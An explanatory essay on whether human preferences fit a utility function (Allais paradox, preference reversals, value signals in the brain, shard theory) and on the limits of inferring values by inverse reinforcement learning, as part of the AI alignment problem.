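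Yudkowsky guessed that he and Wentworth disagreed mainly over whether machine learning could reliably point an AI at a chosen goal, even if a short translation existed. Wentworth answered that he does not expect ordinary training to do this either. He hopes researchers will learn to find the part of an AI that searches for plans and aim it at a concept they have identified. He would begin with work in science and engineering, including running uploaded human minds, because it requires few reflective concepts.

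One commenter, who used to work at MIRI, recalled that Yudkowsky was the more optimistic of the two about ontology identification and expected work on making AI more capable to solve it, because the concept of carbon atoms in a diamond is stable. This is compatible with his later pessimism about values if different minds would form the same concept of diamonds, as they would of electrons, but not of values.

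Another commenter doubts that there is a single human ontology for an AI to discover. We can say that a thermostat wants the temperature to match its setting, but it is unclear whether it wants this for its sensor, the room or the whole world. If it breaks, we could say either that it has changed its mind or that it would want someone to repair it. Knowing everything about its wiring would not settle these questions. A superintelligent AI might likewise find that people's wants can be interpreted in several ways, and its intelligence would not tell it which to choose. Unlike a thermostat, people can object when someone misreads them, but their objections help only to the extent that they already have consistent wants.

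## Do people maximise a utility function?

Taylor's argument assumes that human brains contain one or more approximate utility maximisers. If that is wrong, "the human utility function" may not exist, and no translation could recover it. Decision theorists have worked out exactly which preferences a utility function can represent, and psychologists have spent decades testing whether people have such preferences.

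### What the axioms guarantee

In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about lotteries, meaning options that give each possible outcome some probability. They assumed four things about a person's preferences:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** Someone who likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, likes L at least as much as N.
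- **Continuity.** If M falls between L and N in the person's ranking, some gamble between L and N is exactly as good as M.
- **Independence.** Someone who prefers L to M also prefers a 30 percent chance of L to a 30 percent chance of M, if the other 70 percent brings the same thing either way. The same holds for any other percentage above zero.

Anyone who meets all four conditions has a utility function, and prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The proof shows how to build the function. The worst outcome, say a week with flu, gets 0, and the best, say a week's holiday, gets 1. If the person is indifferent between an ordinary week at home and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of the holiday and a 30 percent chance of flu, the week at home gets 0.7.

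The person doesn't have to calculate or even want to maximise anything. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, so there is no natural way to add one person's utilities to another's, which is another difficulty for an AI meant to serve more than one person. But the conditions look modest, and *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* describes theorems of this type as the most compelling arguments that rational choices maximise expected utility.

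### A sure million

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that most people make in a way that violates independence. Each gamble can be pictured as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| Tickets | 1A | 1B | 2A | 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–89 | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| 90 | $1 million | Nothing | $1 million | Nothing |
| 91–100 | $1 million | $5 million | $1 million | $5 million |

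Offered 1A or 1B, most people take the sure million. Offered 2A or 2B, most take the 10 percent chance of five million over the 11 percent chance of one million. Write U(0), U(1) and U(5) for the utility of winning nothing, one million and five million. Preferring 1A to 1B means that

U(1) > 0.89 U(1) + 0.01 U(0) + 0.10 U(5), and so 0.11 U(1) > 0.01 U(0) + 0.10 U(5).

Preferring 2B to 2A means that

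0.90 U(0) + 0.10 U(5) > 0.89 U(0) + 0.11 U(1), and so 0.01 U(0) + 0.10 U(5) > 0.11 U(1).

The two results contradict each other, so no utility function for money fits both choices. Ordinary caution doesn't explain them either. Someone who values the first million more than 40 times as much as each of the next four should take the sure million, but should then take 2A as well. The two choices differ only in what tickets 1 to 89 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same whichever gamble the person picks.

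Allais thought both choices were reasonable. Someone who draws ticket 90 in gamble 1B has given up a guaranteed fortune, and fear of that disappointment is a real reason to avoid 1B. That fear hardly applies to 2B, where the person expected to win nothing anyway. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky showed people written arguments for and against independence, and few of those who had violated it changed their minds.

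Researchers disagree about how common the pattern is. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox fragile. It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical and the middle prize is close to the top one, and in some designs the opposite pattern is likely. The paradox also depends on whether experimenters present a lottery as a plain list of probabilities or in stages. These findings only partly support utility theory, because a maximiser's choices shouldn't depend on how someone describes the same odds.

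A related pattern, the common ratio effect, is disputed in a similar way. In a survey by Daniel Kahneman and Tversky, 80 percent of people preferred a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80 percent chance of 4,000. When the chances of winning were cut to 25 and 20 percent, 65 percent preferred the larger prize. McGranaghan and colleagues argued in 2024 that random error could produce such results. Suppose everybody prefers the safer option in both pairs, but less strongly in the second, so that people pick it 90 percent of the time in the first pair and only 60 percent in the second. Then 36 percent will switch from safe to risky and only 6 percent the other way, although nobody's preferences violate independence.

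When McGranaghan and colleagues asked people to value gambles instead of choosing between them, they found no systematic effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that the valuation test is biased. They propose a stricter test based on choices, prove that it is unbiased under common models of random error, and find that the effect is very common in existing data. The evidence against independence has therefore survived a serious challenge, though the size of the violation clearly varies with the question asked.

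### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Disappointment cannot explain everything. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 students pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. The students chose a bet from each pair, and about an hour later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

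The students chose the safer bet about half the time, but nearly always put a higher price on the long shot. Of the 173 students, 127 priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. They reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them, so indifference was not the cause.

These bets were imaginary, so Lichtenstein and Slovic also had 14 students play for real money on a roulette wheel. Each student made every choice and named every price three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. When they chose the safer bet, they still priced the long shot higher 56 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent in the first experiment. The opposite reversal was much rarer, at 11 percent. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic reported that gamblers in Las Vegas also reversed their preferences.

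One student whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed had chosen the safer bet over the long shot all three times. He had priced the safer bet at 400 points each time, and the long shot at 500, then 650, then 550. If he traded at his final prices, someone could sell him the long shot for 550 points, take it back in exchange for the safer bet, and then buy the safer bet from him for 400, leaving him with neither bet and 150 fewer points.

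Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually not far enough. People have no such starting point when they choose between two bets. In another of their experiments, the amounts people could win affected only their bids, and the amounts they could lose affected only their choices. This difference between pricing and choosing is a bigger problem for Taylor's assumption than the Allais paradox, because neither the price nor the choice is obviously the real preference. People may partly construct a preference when somebody asks for one.

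### Could any behaviour count as maximising something?

One can still defend utility theory by describing the outcomes in more detail. Suppose U(0) = 0, U(1) = 1 and U(5) = 1.2, and that "winning nothing after turning down a sure million" is a separate outcome with a utility of −2. Gamble 1B is then worth 0.89 + 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.99, slightly less than the sure million, while 2B still beats 2A by 0.12 to 0.11, so the typical answers to Allais's questions maximise expected utility.

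This repair is reasonable, because people do feel that kind of regret. But the mathematics doesn't limit how finely we may divide outcomes. The student's two answers become consistent if we count "owning the long shot when asked for a price" and "owning the long shot when asked to choose" as different outcomes. At the extreme, we could assign a utility of 1 to whatever a person does at each moment and 0 to everything else. That function fits everyone perfectly, but it also fits a stone rolling down a hill, and we can't use it to predict what either will do next.

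A useful utility function has to be much shorter than a list of the behaviour it explains and has to predict new behaviour. A function that needs 1,000 yes-or-no settings to account for 1,000 yes-or-no choices is just a record of those choices. One that needs only 20 settings and also predicts the next 1,000 choices probably reflects something real about the person.

Even if a utility function predicted a person's choices well, that would not show how the person makes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* distinguishes the claim that people choose as if they had utilities and probabilities from the stronger claim that they really have beliefs and desires of that form, which determine their choices. Taylor needs something closer to the stronger claim, because she defines values as what the optimisers in the brain want.

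Human values might also be compact without being a short list of weighted items. De Font-Reaulx argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that people rationally derive many of their values from other values. For example, someone who wants to be a nurse, and learns that nurses need a certificate, will start to want the certificate. On this view, simple utility functions have hidden the structure that would let an AI predict values it has never seen anyone act on. This would support the idea that human values are compact, but the account works best for values that serve other values and leaves open where the basic ones come from.

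### Looking for utility in the brain

Some neuroscientists think they have found something like a utility signal. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey was indifferent between one drop of apple juice and three drops of peppermint tea, those amounts had equal value to it. Some neurons responded to the value of one of the juices on offer. Others responded to the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, firing at about the same rate for one drop of apple as for three of peppermint. The signal didn't depend on where the juices appeared on the screen or which way the monkey had to look.

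People seem to have a comparable signal. In *The root of all value* (2012), Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher combined 13 brain-imaging studies and found that activity in part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex, tracked the value of different kinds of reward on what looked like a single scale. To choose between a snack and some money, the brain needs a way to compare them, and a common scale would provide one.

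Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv dispute this interpretation in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021). They accept that neural activity often rises and falls with value, but so do many other things, such as how much attention an option attracts. They also point out that a brain can choose without computing values. Someone could follow a rule of thumb, such as always buying the cheaper of two tins of tomatoes, without working out what either is worth. The brain could also learn directly which action to take in which situation, by strengthening whatever tendencies led to good results.

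Experiments that change neural activity provide stronger evidence than recordings alone. In 2020 Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues reported that a weak electric current in a monkey's orbitofrontal cortex made individual offers more attractive and shifted choices in the direction they had predicted. A stronger current made choices more erratic. These results make it hard to dismiss the signal as a by-product, at least when monkeys are choosing between juices. But the current may have changed how vividly the monkey represented an offer rather than a number for its value.

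Even if the value signal is real, it may not be the stored utility function an AI would need. Padoa-Schioppa found that the neurons carrying this signal adjust to the range of values on offer, so the same firing rate can stand for a small drink in one session and a large one in another. That suits an animal that only has to compare the options in front of it. The experiments also concern drinks, snacks and small sums of money, and a system that compares those within a second or two may not rank possible futures of the world.

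### Pain and boredom

Pain asymbolia is a different sort of evidence that the brain contains separate wants. People with the condition can usually tell where a pinprick is and how sharp it feels, but they don't pull away or show distress, and some laugh. Many reported patients had damage to the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. So wanting pain to stop is not just a conclusion that any intelligent mind would draw from feeling it.

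Taylor therefore considers avoiding pain a better example of a basic value than boredom, which she thinks is partly learned and serves other values. She would not worry about an AI that resembled a human in everything except boredom, because it would be too ineffective at open-ended tasks to take over.

One commenter thought this confused two reasons for having a desire. Fear of heights helps people survive, but they don't acquire it by working out that survival serves their other goals. They would feel it even where it was useless. Boredom could be innate in the same way, however useful it was to their ancestors. The commenter also suggested that a designer who cared only about capability would build boredom into a young AI and let it fade as the AI learned better ways to explore. An effective adult AI might then never be bored. Taylor replied that she was unsure, but that this would not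 obviously be a problem for human values.

The philosopher Colin Klein argues that patients with asymbolia have lost a general concern for their bodies, since they also fail to react to threats. If he is right, asymbolia still shows that brain damage can remove a want, but "avoid pain" may be too narrow a description of that want. Scientists might find separate motives in the brain and still disagree about what each one is for.

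### Several parts that disagree

Taylor leaves open whether a brain has one utility function or several. Under shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, a person's values are many learned influences on decisions, called shards, each active only in some situations. A child who has enjoyed juice develops a shard that favours juice when some is nearby. An adult might have one shard that responds to cake on the table and another that influences plans for next month's meals, and so plan a diet on Sunday and break it on Monday.

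A brain like this could violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions even if every part of it obeyed them. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students, for example, may have used one process to set prices and another to make choices. The behavioural evidence is therefore strongest against the idea that a single maximiser controls everything, which Taylor never assumed.

Disagreement between parts of a person can also leave them without a preference. Suppose one part cares about pay and another about free time, and the person prefers one job to another only when neither part objects. A legal job pays £80,000 and leaves ten free hours a week, while a teaching job pays £40,000 and leaves 25. Each part objects to one of the jobs, so the person prefers neither. They aren't indifferent, because an indifferent person would prefer the legal job if it paid an extra £1,000, whereas here the part that cares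 about free time would still object.

Such a person violates completeness. Three economists, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, proved in 2004 that someone who meets the other conditions, with a slightly stronger form of continuity, can be described by a set of utility functions instead of one. The person prefers one lottery to another only when every function in the set ranks it at least as high and at least one ranks it higher. People with such gaps in their preferences can avoid exploitation by refusing anything worse than an option they have already given up. Without this rule, the person above might swap the £81,000 legal job for teaching, and then teaching for the £80,000 legal job, and so lose £1,000.

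*Aligning AI with Human Values*, a 2025 workshop draft by the philosopher Ruth Chang, makes such hard choices central to AI design. She calls options like the two jobs "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equal. She wants an AI to bring these cases to a human, whose decision would then help shape what that person values. An AI that filled the gaps with its own numbers would be deciding for the person.

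### Are preferences the right target?

Chang also rejects preferences as the measure of alignment. She imagines a narcissist, Adam, who might still put himself first even if he reasoned logically, had his facts right, held coherent attitudes and had a better imagination. An AI that served his preferences perfectly would not thereby serve human values. She thinks designers go wrong when they replace a value with something measurable that isn't a value. A health-care program that used predicted spending to find the sickest patients missed more than half of the Black patients it should have identified, because they tended to receive less care than equally sick white patients.

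Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reach a related conclusion in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that preferences leave out much of what values mean to people, and that a single utility function hides conflicts between values that can't be measured on a common scale. They propose aligning an AI with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general assistant, and having the people it affects negotiate those standards. We judge doctors in roughly this way, expecting them to follow medical standards even when a patient would prefer a different prescription.

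These objections are persuasive about Adam, but accepting them means someone has to decide which of his preferences reflect human values, or what a good assistant owes to the people it doesn't work for. Chang's proposal needs information about what is good or fair, and people disagree about that at least as much as they disagree about jobs.

### What does "human values" refer to?

Much of the argument under Taylor's post came from people using "values" to mean different things. Taylor meant what the approximate maximisers in the brain want, and she conceded that "wants" might be a better word. One critic took human values to be mostly things people express in language, which language models already represent well. Taylor agreed that an AI could learn to predict what people would say about their values, but she doubted that people who act on their own goals would want an AI to run the future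 on that basis.

Each definition has awkward cases. A man in a strict religious village may praise piety all his life while secretly hating it, and an AI that trusted his words would give him more of it. A smoker who is trying to quit may strongly crave cigarettes, but an AI that served that craving and ignored her considered wish to be rid of it would hardly be serving her values. People who ask for aligned AI probably want some mixture of the two definitions, and neither Taylor nor her critics say how to mix them.

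They also disagreed about how much of people's values is innate. One critic thought values must be largely learned, because the same species produced both Jains, who try to avoid harming any living thing, and the Mongols of Genghis Khan's time. Another argued that upbringing changes what people want as well as what they profess. On this view, many people in cruel societies really held the values they professed.

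Taylor replied that children have an inborn sense of what to aim for, which affects what they later learn. She recalled that children aren't born afraid of snakes but easily learn the fear from others, and that they don't learn to fear flowers this way. Experiments on monkeys support the general idea. In the late 1980s Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed laboratory-raised monkeys edited videos in which another monkey seemed frightened of either toy snakes or flowers. The viewers learned to fear the snakes but not the flowers. Evolution can make some wants much easier to learn than others, so "innate or learned" is partly a false choice. That still allows for a great deal of variation between cultures, and it doesn't show that evolution shaped people's views about justice as it shaped their fears.

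Another commenter pointed out that people say they value a peaceful and stable society, but any maximisers in their brains probably evolved to benefit one person, a family or a small group. An AI that served only those maximisers might neglect peace and stability, which many people would rank among their highest goals.

### What remains of Taylor's argument

Several of Taylor's steps do not depend on people having a utility function. Hard, long-term problems would still favour AIs that plan, and such an AI would still have no automatic reason to want what people want. Translation would also still be necessary, because shards, incomplete preferences and social norms all concern things like food, pain, friends and promises, which an AI with different concepts would have to find in its own model. It might have more to find, since it would need to represent each part of a divided person and the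 situations in which that part has influence.

The problem is worse for her definition of alignment. It uses human values to measure how desirable the world an AI ranks highest is, so it requires those values to give every world a definite score. If human values are instead represented by a set of utility functions, many pairs of worlds would have no ranking, and an AI told to find the best world could only do so by settling questions that people have left open. The instruction to optimise "the human utility function" would then be incomplete even if it were translated perfectly.

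Gaps in people's preferences don't make every outcome debatable. The part of a person that wants money and the part that wants free time can disagree about jobs but both object to being dead. Agreeing that some futures are terrible is enough to give people a reason to care what an AI does, and they can agree on that without completely ranking the others. This counts against Taylor's claim that if humans don't really have values, they don't really value alignment either.

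## Can an AI infer what people want from what they do?

Even if nobody can write down what people value, an AI might learn a good deal about it by watching them. The branch of machine learning that attempts this is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function and a program learns behaviour that earns a high reward. In IRL, the program starts from somebody's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

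An AI that copies a driver's behaviour also copies the driver's mistakes, and it has nothing to copy on a road the driver never used. Given the driver's destination, the AI could find a better route.

### From choices to values

An IRL program must assume something about how people turn their wants into actions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) lists the three most common assumptions. The simplest is that people always choose optimally. Another, called noisy rationality or Boltzmann rationality, is that people tend to choose well but make random mistakes, which become rarer as more is at stake. The last, causal entropy maximisation, is that people act as though they also got some reward for varying their choices.

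Under noisy rationality, the probability that someone in situation *s* takes action *a* is proportional to the exponential of that action's value:

P(*a* | *s*) = exp(β Q(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(β Q(*s*, *b*))

The sum covers every available action *b*. Q(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the person can expect from taking *a* and acting optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliably they choose well.

Suppose a commuter values the train at 2 and the bus at 1, and β is 1. Since e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, the commuter takes the train with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73 percent. This rises to 95 percent when β is 3 and falls to 50 percent when β is 0.

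IRL runs the calculation backwards. If the commuter takes the train on 73 days out of 100, a program that assumes β = 1 infers that the train is worth about 1 more than the bus.

The method works less well on someone who keeps putting things off, because noisy rationality allows for random mistakes but not for the same mistake made repeatedly. Nadia has two children and says that making a will is important to her. She spent 28 of her last 30 free evenings watching television and the other two working on the will. The same program infers that an evening of television is worth about 2.6 more to her than an evening spent on the will, and another year of such evenings would only strengthen this inference.

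Her behaviour has at least three ordinary explanations:

- She may give too much weight to the present. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe people who would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but who, when the thirty days are up, take $100 at once over $110 tomorrow. Nadia may sincerely plan on Monday to write on Friday, and change her mind every Friday.
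- She may underestimate how long the will takes, and so think each evening that it can wait a little longer.
- She may not care about the will, and say she does because people expect it of a parent.

A helpful AI would respond differently in each case. It might arrange a deadline she can't move, give her a realistic estimate, or stop bringing up the subject.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't settle what an irrational agent wants. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner *p*, which turns R into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The result is a policy π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation, so *p*(R) = π.

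They assume that the AI already knows π perfectly, so it can predict everything Nadia does. Watching her for longer, or in new situations, would teach it nothing. It still has to split π into a planner and a reward function.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. This is true because one possible planner outputs π whatever the reward function is. What Nadia does in the evenings is therefore compatible with her wanting the will made, wanting it never made, or wanting something unrelated to it.

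Three of the splits that fit are especially simple, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate:

| Planner | Reward function | What this would mean for Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: outputs her behaviour whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing, and acts as she does anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does, and never makes a mistake |
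| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she least wants to do |

An AI that believed the first row would have no reason to do anything for her, while one that believed the second would help her avoid the will for the rest of her life.

An AI that acts without knowing which reward function is right risks regret, which is the reward it loses by not acting optimally. Suppose it must choose between A and B, and either could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to the person. If it picks A, its regret could be as high as 2, since A might be worth −1 and B might be worth 1. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is at most 1. A theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues shows that, in general, whatever the AI does, its regret under some reward function will be at least half of the worst possible.

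This result describes the worst case over all reward functions, including ones no human has ever had. It rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that an AI with sensible expectations about people would do badly.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists face a similar difficulty, because infinitely many theories fit any set of observations. They usually prefer the simpler theories, a principle known as Occam's razor. Nobody would explain Nadia's behavior by saying that she always does what she least wants, and we might hope that a preference for simplicity would rule out such explanations.

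Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces Nadia's behaviour is a million bits long. Any planner and reward function that fit her behaviour become a program that reproduces it once you add a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function. If that instruction takes 100 bits, no pair that fits can be shorter than 999,900 bits. The degenerate pairs need only the million-bit program and a few short instructions. If those also take 100 bits, the degenerate pairs are at most 1,000,100 bits long, within 200 bits of the shortest length possible.

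The same reasoning applies to a sensible explanation and its opposite. Suppose Nadia really wants a will, enjoys television and overvalues the present. A second explanation reverses everything she wants, so that she hopes to die without a will, and has the planner reverse those wants back before it does anything else. This explanation predicts the same behaviour and is only a few symbols longer.

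Such comparisons depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation of Nadia is the single symbol 0 and every other explanation is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to languages in which short programs can perform basic operations, such as picking the largest number from a list.

The degenerate explanations are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be. A preference for simplicity would still pick out the sensible explanation if it were equally simple and a little extra information excluded the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is much more complex, but they offer this as a conjecture. A sensible explanation has to record how far each bias affects each decision. In one well-known experiment, people were willing to pay more for goods after thinking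 about the last digits of their social security numbers if those digits were high. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of someone's biases would have to include such details. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. Psychologists have found that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and one person's account of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

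One critic replied that this argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and that split also has degenerate versions. For example, one could say that the universe began as nothing and that a single law lists everything that happened afterwards. Few people conclude from this that a preference for simplicity is useless in physics.

The critic also pointed out that even if the evidence shows that the sensible explanation of Nadia is complicated, it doesn't show that this explanation is more complicated than the alternatives, because the shortest program for her behaviour may be complicated too. That program might even be her real planner running on her real reward function. In that case every degenerate explanation would contain the sensible one, so a search that started with the simplest explanations would reach the sensible one first.

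Armstrong answered that the sensible explanation has to produce two complicated things, Nadia's behaviour and a record of where it falls short of what she wants. Unless some short rule derives the record from the behaviour, an explanation that produces both must be longer than one that produces only the behaviour. Philosophers and economists have long looked for such a rule, and nobody has found one. Armstrong also thought the comparison with physics was misleading. A physicist who could predict everything would have solved the main problem, but an AI that could predict everything Nadia did would still not know how to help her.

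The critic was right that the paper leaves this open. But the hypothesis requires the brain to run a planner on a reward function. That seems unlikely if people use one process to choose between bets and another to price them, as Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments suggest. The critic suspected, for a similar reason, that simplicity is not enough. A good theory of the brain will probably describe many interacting parts, and people would then have to debate which parts an AI should serve and which it should correct for.

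### What people assume about one another

Most people who knew Nadia would have a fair idea of why she puts off the will, and they would often agree with one another. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems apply to them too, so they must be relying on shared beliefs as well as her behaviour and a preference for simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs normative assumptions because they concern what someone is likely to want and what counts as acting reasonably. They might include the belief that people rarely want to be ill, or that a parent who puts off an unpleasant job may still want it done. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the difficulty to David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

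The essay *Preferences as an instinctive stance* adds that people read preferences into behaviour mainly to find out what somebody wants so that they can help, rather than to predict what that person will do.

Designers could build such assumptions into an AI, and the theorems don't suggest that this would be hopeless. A couple of bits of information would exclude the three degenerate explanations. But Armstrong warned that others almost as bad would replace them, and that designers who kept excluding bad explanations one by one would end up specifying the right answer by hand.

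Asking Nadia what she wants gives the AI useful evidence but doesn't solve the problem, because speaking is also something she does, so a complete policy already includes her answers. Under one planner, she says "I really should finish that will" because she wants to finish it, and under another, because she wants her sister to think well of her. To learn from her words, an AI has to assume that people usually mean what they say about their regrets. This assumption is reasonable but normative, and it fails for the man in the strict village who praises a piety he hates.

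Brain data would provide evidence that behaviour can't. If a scan showed Nadia's brain comparing the will with the television, the indifferent planner would be hard to defend, because it ignores rewards. But the scan wouldn't show which signals were wants. Suppose one signal pulls her towards the television and a weaker one makes her feel guilty about the will. Somebody would still have to decide whether the first is a want or a bias, and whether the second is a want or a habit left over from childhood.

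### How accurate do the assumptions have to be?

Any assumption about how people choose will be at least slightly wrong, so it matters a great deal whether small errors do much damage. Skalse and Abate have proved a series of results about this. In their 2023 paper they used two standards of success. The weaker one requires the inferred reward function to favour the same best course of action as the true one. The stronger one requires it to rank every possible course of action in the same order. The table shows which errors each assumption can tolerate:

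| Assumption about people | Errors that leave the best course of action right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational | Any, as long as the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best actions most often | Only a wrong value of β |
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Causal entropy maximising | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on variety |

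This is encouraging for noisy rationality when people's mistakes are irregular. The program doesn't need the exact formula if people choose what is best for them more often than any other option. Nadia doesn't meet that condition if she really wants the will done, because her most common choice is then the wrong one. A wrong β does no harm because it only scales all the inferred values by the same factor. For example, a program that takes the commuter to be less reliable than he is will also take him to be more eager for the train than he is.

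Under any of the three assumptions, the inferred reward function can be wrong if the AI is mistaken about the discount rate, the factor by which people scale down rewards for each step they have to wait, or about how likely an action is to lead to each result. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that even a small mistake about these quantities can lead to a large error in the reward function, contrary to what they had expected in 2023. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means that both rank all courses of action alike and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. However small the mistake about the discount rate, errors of up to 0.5 are possible.

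A small mistake about how much a person discounts the future can lead a program to infer the wrong reward function. Imagine a reward function that gives someone 990 points for entering a certain room and takes away 1,000 when they leave it one step later. A person with a discount rate of 0.99 counts the later loss as 990, so the two cancel out and the room has no effect on their behaviour. Nobody can tell from watching this person whether their reward function contains those points. At a discount rate of 0.98, the loss counts as only 980, so each visit is worth 10. A program that wrongly assumes 0.98 will therefore treat the reward functions with and without those points as very different. Since the person behaves the same way under both, whatever the program infers must be badly wrong for at least one of them.

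Few people have wants like those in the room example. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of these results, as long as the true one is still allowed. Designers would again need to know something about human wants in advance.

They also prove that a very small error in the observed behaviour can lead to almost the largest possible error in the inferred reward function. This holds for noisy rationality and for any other assumption under which behaviour changes smoothly with reward. If the commuter valued the train at only 0.01 more than the bus, he would take it 50.25 percent of the time, and if he preferred the bus by the same amount, 49.75 percent. A slight miscount would reverse the preference an AI inferred. This mistake matters little if he really is nearly indifferent, but it could matter a lot if he cares a great deal and chooses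 almost at random.

Practical results have been less discouraging than the theorems. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites simulations by Lawrence Chan and colleagues that used many models of bias from psychology. In those simulations, wrong assumptions about people led to large errors, but more accurate assumptions reduced the errors. Other researchers have built programs that allow for particular biases, such as overvaluing the present or disliking risk.

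### Options nobody considered

A program can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a robot that watches someone buy peanuts. The shop sells an expensive packet in flashy wrapping and a cheaper, plainer one with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. The robot assumes the shopper saw both, and concludes the shopper likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

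Under the formula for noisy rationality, this goes wrong quickly. Suppose the robot starts out thinking it equally likely that the shopper values the flashy packet at 2 more than the plain one or at 2 less. With β at 1, the first kind of shopper buys the flashy packet 88 percent of the time and the second kind 12 percent. After one purchase the robot is therefore 88 percent sure that the shopper prefers the flashy packet, and after three it is 99.8 percent sure. The correct answer is still 50 percent, because a shopper who sees only the flashy packet will buy it whatever they prefer. Similarly, Nadia may be too tired after the children's bedtime to think about trusts and guardians, in which case working on the will was never really an option.

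Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in simulation. In each of four 20-by-20 grids with lava on some squares, a robot had to reach a goal worth 2 points. A simulated person showed the robot the best route from a limited set, and the robot inferred what the person wanted while assuming the person had chosen from a different set. The researchers then compared the robot's performance with what it would have been had it known the actual set. They ran 24 trials for each of five kinds of error.

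In every group, the robot lost no points in the typical trial. When the best route was in both the person's set and the robot's, the average loss was close to zero, and some errors helped. The average loss was far higher, at 2.06 points, when the robot's set included a better route than any the person had and left out some of the person's routes. The largest loss in a single trial was 24.7 points. A person whose routes all crossed lava would choose the least bad one, and if the robot assumed that shorter, safer routes were available, it could conclude that the person preferred long routes through lava.

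In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people tend to when they hear the word "goal". The best route avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. The robot lost 0.67 points because of this single mismatch.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards assuming that people had many options, since this makes the worst kind of error less likely. But this advice would not have helped in the peanut example, where the robot's mistake was to assume one option too many.

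### Learning the biases from data

If designers can't list people's biases correctly, an AI might learn those biases along with what people want. Shah and colleagues tried this with simulated agents in small mazes. They created six kinds of agent, including one that always chose optimally, one that planned only a few steps ahead and one that was overconfident about where its moves would take it. They also made a noisy version of each, making twelve in all. They gave their program 8,000 examples of an agent's behaviour, and it used a neural network to represent the agent's planner.

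Shah and colleagues scored each method by letting an ideal planner pursue the rewards it had inferred, and measuring how much of the best possible true reward that earned. These are the averages over all twelve agents:

| Method | Share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume that the agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume that the agent is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from 7,000 examples with known rewards | 89.5% |
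| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from nothing | 2.6% |

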